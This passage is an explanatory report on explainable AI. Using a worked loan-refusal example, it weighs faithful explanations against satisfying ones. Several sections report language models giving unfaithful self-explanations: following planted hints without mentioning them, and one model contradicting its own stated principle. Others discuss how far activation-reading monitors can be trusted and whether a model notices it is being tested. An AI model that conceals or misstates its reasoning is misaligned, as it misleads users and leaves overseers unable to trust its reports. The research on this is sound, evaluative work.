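# Explainable AI and its dilemma: faithful explanations, satisfying explanations, and explanation as dialogue or ritual

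## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods and research meant to make AI decisions understandable to people. An engineer may use it to look for faults in a system, while a person affected by a decision usually has several questions at once. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes one framework for describing all XAI methods, gives the example of a loan applicant turned down by an automated credit-scoring system. The applicant wants to know why the system decided as it did, whether the decision was fair, and what could change it.

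Early AI programs could explain their decisions fairly easily. MYCIN, a 1970s research system for diagnosing bloodstream infections, applied rules that its programmers had written by hand, so it could display the rules behind any diagnosis. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the outputs fit a large collection of past examples, and nobody writes the rules. The finished model may predict very well without containing anything a person would recognise as a reason. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that the internal state of such a model can consist of millions of interdependent variables and is extremely difficult to convey to a layperson. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*,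 note that even data specialists often regard current models as "black boxes".

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both a model too complicated for any human to understand and a model that its owner keeps secret. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts were using to estimate the risk of reoffending. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could understand COMPAS if the company published it. Publishing a large neural network would help much less, because an engineer can inspect every parameter and still not know why the network produced a given answer.

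XAI set out to close this gap and to increase users' trust. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, describes the field's running hypothesis that making systems more transparent will help users understand them and therefore trust them. Transparency may not help users understand a system, however, and users who understand it may still not trust it. The makers of AI systems also have their own reason to want that trust, because users who do not trust a model will not use it.

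### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation. Take an invented lender that scores each applicant as follows:

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × number of missed payments − 1.0 if the applicant has been under two years at the address

The lender approves anyone who scores 1.0 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000, one missed payment and a recent move scores 2.0 − 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.2, so the lender refuses the loan. The model is transparent in what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls the strictest sense, because a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Real credit scoring is more complex but can use a similar method. Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a motive for using logistic regression,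 which also starts from a weighted sum.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models of this sort. She compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a list of three if-then rules that an algorithm learned from Florida data and that uses only age, sex and past offences. The two predict rearrest about equally well. In her experience, complicated models have little or no advantage when the data are a table of meaningful features, and she had not yet found a high-stakes application that required a black box. But readability depends on a model's size as well as its form. Lipton observes that a weighted sum over a very large number of features may be harder for a person to follow than a compact neural network. Many systems now in use also have no readable alternative, because no short list of rules can do tasks such as holding a conversation or translating a contract.

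### Accounts produced after the fact

Those systems can be given only post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a decision by a method separate from the computation that made it. Much of XAI consists of such methods. The best known are feature attribution methods, which give each input a score for how much it contributed to the output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the attribution method LIME. To explain a decision about one case, such as an email, LIME makes many copies with some of the words deleted, runs the black-box model on each copy, and records the outputs. It then fits a small weighted sum to those outputs, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original and limiting how many words the sum can include. The weights are the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour near that one case and may be wrong elsewhere.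 One demonstration used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME traced its predictions to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion, a flaw the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the "Atheism" group.

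Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together, treating the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. The method starts with the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and records how the expected prediction shifts at each step. Since the order can matter, it averages the shifts over all possible orders. Each feature's average shift is its contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Lundberg and Lee show that only this way of dividing up the prediction has this property and two others: a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

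For a weighted sum whose features vary independently of one another, all this reduces to a short formula: the weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose that the lender's average applicant earns 50,000 and has half a missed payment, and that one applicant in five has moved recently. The average score is then 1.9, and SHAP accounts for the fall to 0.2 like this:

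| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Recent move | 1 (yes) | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

A factor's contribution depends on the other applicants as well as on the model. If half of all applicants had moved recently, the contribution of the move would shrink to −0.5, even if the lender changed none of the model's weights. US credit law has long used similar comparisons. A sample refusal letter from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, lists the reasons why the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants".

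A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, without reference to the crowd. Wachter and her co-authors, who proposed it for automated decisions, give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, and finding it requires only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. They wanted explanations to show why a decision came out as it did, give grounds for contesting it, and show what would bring a better result next time. Counterfactuals and attributions can conflict. In the table, the missed payment contributes least to the low score, yet without it the applicant would have reached 1.0 and got the loan.

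Language models can also give self-explanations, which are their own accounts, in words, of why they gave an answer. These are the easiest explanations to get, since the user only has to ask. Before chatbots were common, Lipton discussed a system in which one model chose actions while another learned to put the strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. He warned that such explanations might sound plausible without describing the decisions faithfully. A present-day language model does both jobs in one network, but it generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so a sentence can be a likely continuation without correctly describing the computation. Lipton adds that people, too, may decide by one process and explain by another.

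The worry applies to post-hoc methods generally. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, which the original never used. The explanation would match most of the outputs but misstate how the original model produced them. It would lack faithfulness, which in this report means how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output.

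### Explaining and understanding

A person may receive an accurate explanation and still not understand it. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Miller quotes, allows for this when he says that a person who explains an event has information about its causes and "tries to convey it to someone else". Zhong separates giving an account from making sense of one, and insists that whether a recipient has understood is an empirical question, which showing more information on the screen does not settle.

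Paterakis and colleagues describe how the attempt fails in practice. Engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have supplied a transparent rationale. But the managers or clinicians who receive it want to know other things, such as how the prediction would change if they intervened, or whether they can rely on the data. The SHAP table above could fail the refused applicant in the same way. It would show how far a recent move had pushed the score below other people's average, but not what the applicant could do about it.

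### One refusal, four explanations

To explain the decision, the lender could give the applicant the full list of weights, the pass mark and the score of 0.2. This explanation would be accurate and complete. The applicant could check the sum, dispute the missed payment if the record is mistaken, and work out what any change would do. But following it takes some arithmetic and patience, and Miller reports that people rarely expect a complete set of causes; they pick out one or two. This is a small problem with three weights, but a full list of three thousand would be useless to almost everyone.

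The lender could offer counterfactuals instead. Without the recent move the score would have been 1.2, without the missed payment 1.0, and with an income of 56,000 also 1.0, each enough for approval. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that a change in a feature may not correspond to anything a person can do. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, can stay put until the move is no longer recent, and may or may not be able to find another 16,000 a year. The lender also chooses which counterfactuals to show. If it mentions only income, the applicant never learns that the missed payment counted. If it shows all three with their scores, anyone who knows that the score is a weighted sum can work out the weights. The penalty for moving is 1.2 − 0.2, the penalty for a missed payment is 1.0 − 0.2, and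 the value of each extra thousand of income is 0.8 divided by 16. Barocas and colleagues identify this as a general tension, because firms that want to protect their models have reason to give few explanations.

A third possibility is to write, "Your debts are high for your income." This is short, specific and believable, but false, because the model does not use debt. An applicant who believes it may spend a year paying off a loan without changing the score. US law forbids this explanation because lenders must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. The official notes to the rule, in the copy kept by CustomsMobile, add that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on a standard form if it did not use that factor. Congressional drafters, in a passage that Barocas and colleagues quote, gave both a short residence in the area and an over-extended financial position as examples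 of helpful reasons. The first would be true of this applicant and the second invented, but the applicant, who sees only the letter, could not tell which was which from the wording.

Finally, the lender could write, "You did not meet our criteria." This is true, but the applicant already knew it from the refusal. Researchers call a statement that has the form of an explanation but gives no new information a placebic explanation. The same drafters complained of consumers "being told only that they do not meet a particular creditor's standards", and the regulation rejects a notice that reports only a failure to reach the qualifying score. But it requires little more detail than that, since a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

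An auditor would ask for the weights, and an applicant who hopes to borrow next year would probably do best with the counterfactuals. A lender that mainly wants the applicant to leave satisfied might find that the story about debts works as well as either, and that the empty sentence takes the least effort to write. Which of the four explanations is best, and by whose standard?

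## Faithfulness: whether an explanation is true to the model

One answer is that the best explanation is the most faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The sentence about the applicant's debts is plausible but unfaithful. The full list of weights is faithful, though an applicant might well find it less convincing.

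Jacovi and Goldberg, like Lipton, warn that a program trained on people's explanations will learn to write plausible explanations that may not be faithful. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A readable explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Researchers can therefore discredit almost any method by finding a counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many papers do little more than that. They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or group of inputs.

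Nobody can measure faithfulness by reading explanations alone. A person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same caution to models that are supposed to be readable, the kind Rudin favors. Some researchers treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly a language model draws on each word, as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them. Anyone can check the lender's three-term sum by hand, but researchers have to rely on indirect tests for larger models.

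### Deleting what the explanation names

To test a feature attribution, a researcher removes the inputs it ranks highest, runs the model again and checks whether the output changes. If the attribution is faithful, removing the lowest-ranked inputs should have little effect.

The refused applicant scored 0.2 and needed 1.0. Removing the address penalty raises the score by 1.0, and removing the missed payment raises it by 0.8. Removing "debt" doesn't change the score, since the model has no such term. The tester can therefore identify the false explanation without seeing the weights. But removing either real penalty turns the refusal into an approval, so a tester who recorded only decisions would wrongly conclude that the two mattered equally.

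Income is harder to remove, because every applicant has some value for it. The tester could set it to zero or to the average applicant's 50,000, and the choice changes the result:

| Factor | Change in score when set to zero | Change in score when set to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Recent move | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Missed payment | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Income | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Debt | 0 | 0 |

The missed payment contributes more to the refusal than income when the test replaces values with zeros, but less when it replaces them with averages. Using averages gives the SHAP contributions from the earlier table with the signs reversed, so a tester who used zeros would penalize SHAP for a ranking that is correct by its own definition. Two attribution methods can disagree in the same way without either being wrong, because they compare the applicant with different baselines.

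The deletion test also assumes that each input contributes independently, as it does in the lender's sum. Suppose the lender instead subtracted 1.0 once from anyone with a missed payment or a recent move. For an applicant with both, removing either one alone would change nothing, so the test would wrongly indicate that neither mattered. A variant called comprehensiveness removes at once everything the explanation names, and would detect the penalty if the explanation named both factors. Such combinations are common in language. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking case in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. The match between the two supports the verdict, which a score for a single word cannot express.

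Large language models make it harder still to test an explanation by removing the words it names. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model may still predict the sentiment of a text after the tester has removed every word that carries sentiment. An explanation that named those words may have been unfaithful, or the model may have fallen back on what it learned in training once the words were gone. The output can also change for reasons unrelated to the explanation, as when deleting a comma alters the answer or a mangled text leads the model to refuse.

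### Comparing with a known answer

A tester who knows what a model uses can check an explanation against it directly, as with the lender's weights. For a neural network, the tester usually has to set up the test so that they know what the network uses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports such tests on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that an attribution method scores as important. One network learned to name the shape in an image, and another learned to name the digit. A correct map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and the maps did this.

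The result shows that the methods can work on a task built to have a clear answer. It is less informative about a medical classifier, for which nobody knows the correct map. Even in a constructed task, the tester must make sure the network learned the intended feature rather than a shortcut.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against scoring an explanation's faithfulness by its overlap with the evidence people say they would use, because that evidence shows what the model ought to use. For example, LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier pointed to words like "Posting". It would have scored badly against the choices of a person who had highlighted the religious vocabulary, but it was useful because it revealed that the model relied on the wrong words.

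### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that stays the same once all the weights are random cannot explain what the network learned.

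Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would affect the score, changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. So did the maps from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which resembles the gradient method but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the test because it produced the same maps however much of the network they randomised. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed.

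In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They also found that its maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without a trained model. An outline of a bird is a plausible reason for answering "bird", even if the network did not use it.

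Judging by eye can also mislead in subtler cases. With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped correlating with the original signs almost at once.

Passing this test proves little, since a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what they do. Later papers also questioned what a failure proves. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that parts of a network with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good explanation should change only partly. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) notes that a randomised model may still make meaningful predictions,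 in which case an unchanged explanation is not necessarily wrong. Guided backpropagation passed on the redesigned tasks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, though that paper still accepts that a method which ignores the model is useless for debugging it.

The tests also give conflicting results. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* starts from the observation that randomisation tests rank explanation methods differently from measures based on the model's output. A developer could choose the test that favours a preferred method, so a claim that a method is faithful means little until the developer names the test. Sun concludes that no single metric is sufficient across tasks.

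### Predicting answers to altered inputs

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. An observer who knows that the recent move lowered the applicant's score by 1.0 can predict that the lender would approve the same person if they had not moved recently, while one who believes the story about debts will expect another refusal. Unlike deletion, this test works on explanations in ordinary prose, and averaging the results over many cases measures how faithful the explanations are.

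But correct predictions do not guarantee a correct account of the process. In Rudin's example, a rule about race mimics a model based on age and criminal history, and an observer could use that rule to predict the model's outputs quite well. It also matters what the observer is predicting. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to tell good answers from bad ones and make better decisions, although every highlight was false. Predicting the model's answers to new cases is a stricter task, and these highlights would not show an observer which inputs mattered.

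The altered case must also be close to the original. In an example from earlier work, a language model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. This explanation is little help in predicting whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, unless the observer knows what weight the model would give for the bill.

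### Language models explaining themselves

Self-explanations have had a poor reputation since 2023, when Turpin and colleagues put biased hints into prompts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts that models followed these hints without mentioning them in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out step by step. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors often left the answer unchanged. Chen and colleagues repeated the hint test in 2025 with cues such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and again found that models used hints their reasoning did not mention.

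Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests have less and less to detect, because stronger models fall for planted hints less often. They measured how much self-explanations help an observer predict a model's answers, using seven datasets and 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read a short description, made a two-way choice and explained its answer. The choices included whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, and which of two groups a car should hit.

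For each case, Mayne and colleagues took a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. This gave them 7,000 pairs without having to invent unnatural examples. The observers were five other language models, not people. Each observer saw the original case and answer and predicted the answer to the second case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers expressed the improvement as a share of the possible improvement:

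normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for instance, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. Across the 18 models the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. Accuracy itself rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion held when the researchers replaced the explanations with the models' reasoning traces. The gain varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

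Perhaps any sensible explanation of the same answer would have helped as much. To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, and averaged the results for the top three models in each family:

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
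| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Herrewijnen and colleagues' strongest claim, that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. But the advantage is small. About nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so an outsider who knew only the case and the answer had most of the useful information. The headline figures therefore overstate how much the explanations reveal about the model, even if they are useful for prediction.

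Some explanations made observers' predictions worse. For the ten models whose results Mayne and colleagues list, all five observers predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers exchanged the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to the principle it had given.

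Inconsistency explains part of the remaining error, because a model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next cannot be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, against the 35.6% that Mayne and colleagues measured, so most of the shortfall must have other causes. Despite the dilemma above, they found little sign that models were hiding social bias. In the income task, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex and age did not.

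These were mostly choices about short, tidy records, with no clear incentive for the models to conceal anything. Evidence from images is less encouraging. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports tests of eight open models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object from each picture, such as a backpack, measured how far the model's answer probabilities moved, and checked whether its explanations mentioned the object. The chain of thought sometimes left out an object whose removal had shifted the probabilities a great deal, or mentioned one whose removal had made little difference. Explanations written after the answer tracked these shifts better than reasoning written before it, so reasoning that comes before an answer is not necessarily the more faithful explanation.

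One of the image study's two measures can overstate a model's faithfulness, because it records a failure only when the answer flips and the explanation omits the object. If removing the object flipped the answer in 5 cases out of 100, a model that never mentioned the object would still score 95%. Many models scored close to the maximum. The other measure, which correlates mentions with the size of the shift, is more informative. In a manual check of 141 examples, about 12% had a faulty edit or description.

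Written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to how current models reach their answers. It can improve predictions on average, but it is not enough to establish why a model gave a particular answer. This judgement is partly an extrapolation, because newer systems have already replaced the strongest models in these experiments.

### Putting a model's internal states into words

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal states instead of relying on the model's own account. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating activations into English, developed at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

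A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

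Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires the description to be true, or even readable. In principle, the two parts could come to use a code that people can't read. To keep the text in English, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for departing from what it had learned. The descriptions still contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, an NLA may name a king the text never mentions.

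Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem goes beyond occasional errors, because a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that everything in it is true. They imagine a description with two claims: that the state becomes active on apologetic words such as "sorry", and that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. The claim about the words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, a researcher could delete the claim about bad news without making the reconstruction worse. A false claim about the state's purpose would also go undetected if its wording did not change the rebuilt activation.

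They contrast this with experiments that change the state itself. Lindsey and colleagues asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misidentified the feature, the answer should not have changed in that way. Reconstruction provides no comparable way to refute a claim about what a state does.

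*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the difference between identifying a state and describing it correctly on one publicly released NLA. The reconstructor stood in for a human monitor, with the advantage that it could compare descriptions with the real activation. It preferred the correct description to descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description that differed from the original in a single false claim, it preferred the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The false claims concerned only the content of the conversation, which anyone can check against the transcript, and claims about a model's intentions should be harder to check.

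More training may not fix this. According to Šekrst and Geld, the Anthropic team found that the rate of invented claims stayed flat as training went on. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in three open models, invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

NLA descriptions can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them to generate hypotheses, look for recurring themes, and check their conclusions by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Following this lead, the researchers found faulty training data in which translated prompts were paired with untranslated replies. In another case, the model was writing a couplet, and the description of its state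 at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two to steer the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld accept these checks but note that they are least available where people most want to use NLAs, such as for finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often. But the same would happen if the state only registered artificial-looking text. Šekrst and Geld therefore propose that NLA reports present claims about what a state does separately from the words that identify it, and label those claims as hypotheses until someone has changed the state and observed what the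 model does.

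## Satisfaction: what makes people accept an explanation

The lender could also judge its four explanations by asking applicants to rate them. XAI researchers call what these ratings measure satisfaction, and *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists questionnaires and interviews as the usual ways to measure it. Satisfaction is worth measuring because an applicant who finds an explanation useless will probably ignore it, even if it is faithful. But ratings indicate quality only if people rate better explanations higher.

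### Rating an explanation

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as how far users feel they understand the system. It distinguishes satisfaction from goodness, which other researchers judge with a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. A clear and precise letter can still leave an applicant dissatisfied if it answers a question the applicant did not ask. Finding out whether users who feel they understand a system really do requires a different kind of test.

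Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which users score from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). These are four of them:

- "From the explanation, I understand how the [tool] works."
- "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail."
- "This explanation of how the [tool] works is useful to my goals."
- "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the [tool]."

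None of the eight statements is about whether the explanation is true. One mentions accuracy, but it means the system's accuracy. An applicant who believed the false story about debts could strongly agree with all eight.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their evidence is thin. They asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful, or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and they dropped one that many found confusing. Most of these people were specialists, and Miller warns that those who understand models best are poor judges of what is useful to lay users. Hoffman and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha is closer to 1 when people who rate one statement highly tend to rate the others highly too. The statements therefore seem to measure something in common, but a high alpha doesn't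 establish that it is satisfaction.

They then checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. Experts had helped to write the good versions, and the researchers had made the bad ones sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. With so few raters, even this large difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < .08 rather than p < .05). The higher average also exceeds 40, the maximum for eight statements scored from 1 to 5, so the raters presumably used a different version of the scale or a different scoring. The bad explanations were also obviously bad, and a fluent explanation that is false or empty would be a harder test of the scale.

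Researchers still use the scale, sometimes with changes. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for instance, changes the first statement from whether users understand how the system works to whether they "know" how it works. Small changes like this make scores harder to compare between studies. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a systematic review, finds a general lack of validation and standardisation in the field's user studies and recommends developing validated questionnaires.

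The scale can still detect differences in content. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compares a robot's explanations across three conditions. Participants rated the explanations with richer and more actionable information as more complete than those in one of the other conditions (p = .046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The difference in "sufficient detail" was not quite significant after the same correction (p = .058). People can apparently notice when an explanation contains more, although they are rating how complete it looks to them.

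### What people look for

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil, and the best answer depends on it. Suppose the refused applicant has a neighbour with the same income and one missed payment, who moved in five years ago. The neighbour scores 1.2 and gets the loan, so the applicant's recent move explains why the lender approved the neighbour and not the applicant. Suppose also that the applicant's sister has the same income and moved recently, but has never missed a payment. She scores 1.0 and gets the loan, so the applicant's missed payment explains the difference. Both explanations are faithful, but an applicant who was thinking of the sister would find the one about the move irrelevant.

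Miller adds that cognitive biases influence which one or two causes people pick out. Experiments partly support this preference for short explanations. According to the 2018 survey, Lage and colleagues found that satisfaction fell as explanations became more complex. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated counterfactual explanations in 30 scenarios. The most satisfying ones tended to be neither too simple nor too complex, and to score well on feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. A letter telling the applicant to earn another 16,000 a year would probably score lower on feasibility. Most of these ratings rose and fell together, though, so they may reflect participants' overall impression of each explanation rather than separate judgements.

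According to Miller, people also find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with a cause for the pattern. If the lender wrote that people who have moved recently repay less often, most applicants would want to know why.

A good explainer also considers what the listener already believes, as people do in conversation. Explanations that clash with those beliefs can make a system look worse than it is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations of its decisions. When the explanations made little sense to them, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could observe it as they used the system. People may therefore underestimate a model that reaches correct answers in unfamiliar ways when it is explained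 faithfully.

The story about debts does well on all these criteria. It gives a single cause, addresses why the lender refused the loan instead of granting it, and matches what many people assume about lenders. Miller says that truth matters in explanation, but a falsehood the applicant cannot detect will not lower the rating.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

"You did not meet our criteria" should do badly by the same criteria, because it gives no cause at all. The idea that people might accept it anyway goes back to a psychology experiment that had nothing to do with computers. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy and made the request in one of three ways:

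- with no reason: "May I use the xerox machine?"
- with a placebic reason: "because I have to make copies"
- with a real reason: "because I'm in a rush"

The placebic reason is empty because nobody uses a photocopier for anything else. Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares of people who agreed, with the size of each group in brackets:

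| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (15) | 93% (15) | 94% (16) |
| Large | 24% (25) | 24% (25) | 42% (24) |

For a small favour, an empty, or "placebic", reason worked as well as a real one. Langer and colleagues argue that people were following a habitual script of agreeing to a request that comes with a reason, without attending to what the reason was. When the favour took more effort, they listened to the reason, and an empty one worked no better than none. On this theory, a placebic explanation is unlikely to satisfy someone refused a loan, who will probably read the letter closely.

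Popular accounts of the study by Langer and colleagues usually leave out the large favours. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, includes them. Over both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the placebic reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the placebic reason raised agreement only half as much as the real one. Its 12.5-point advantage over no reason has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance. Even the famous result for small favours is based on only 14 out of 15 people agreeing with the placebic reason, compared with 9 out of 15 without a reason. The man who ran half of the sessions also knew what the researchers expected to find.

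Attempts to repeat the experiment have not settled the matter. In Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), people at photocopiers agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the content. Two further studies in the same paper, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, although Folkes had changed some of the wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. The blog summary *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009) describes a later experiment by Key and colleagues, with 129 students, as a replication. The summary focuses on personality and reports that students who enjoy thinking hard were just as likely to give way as those who do not.

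The experiment also measured compliance, which is different from satisfaction. Someone may let a stranger go first out of politeness without finding the reason convincing.

### Empty reasons from software

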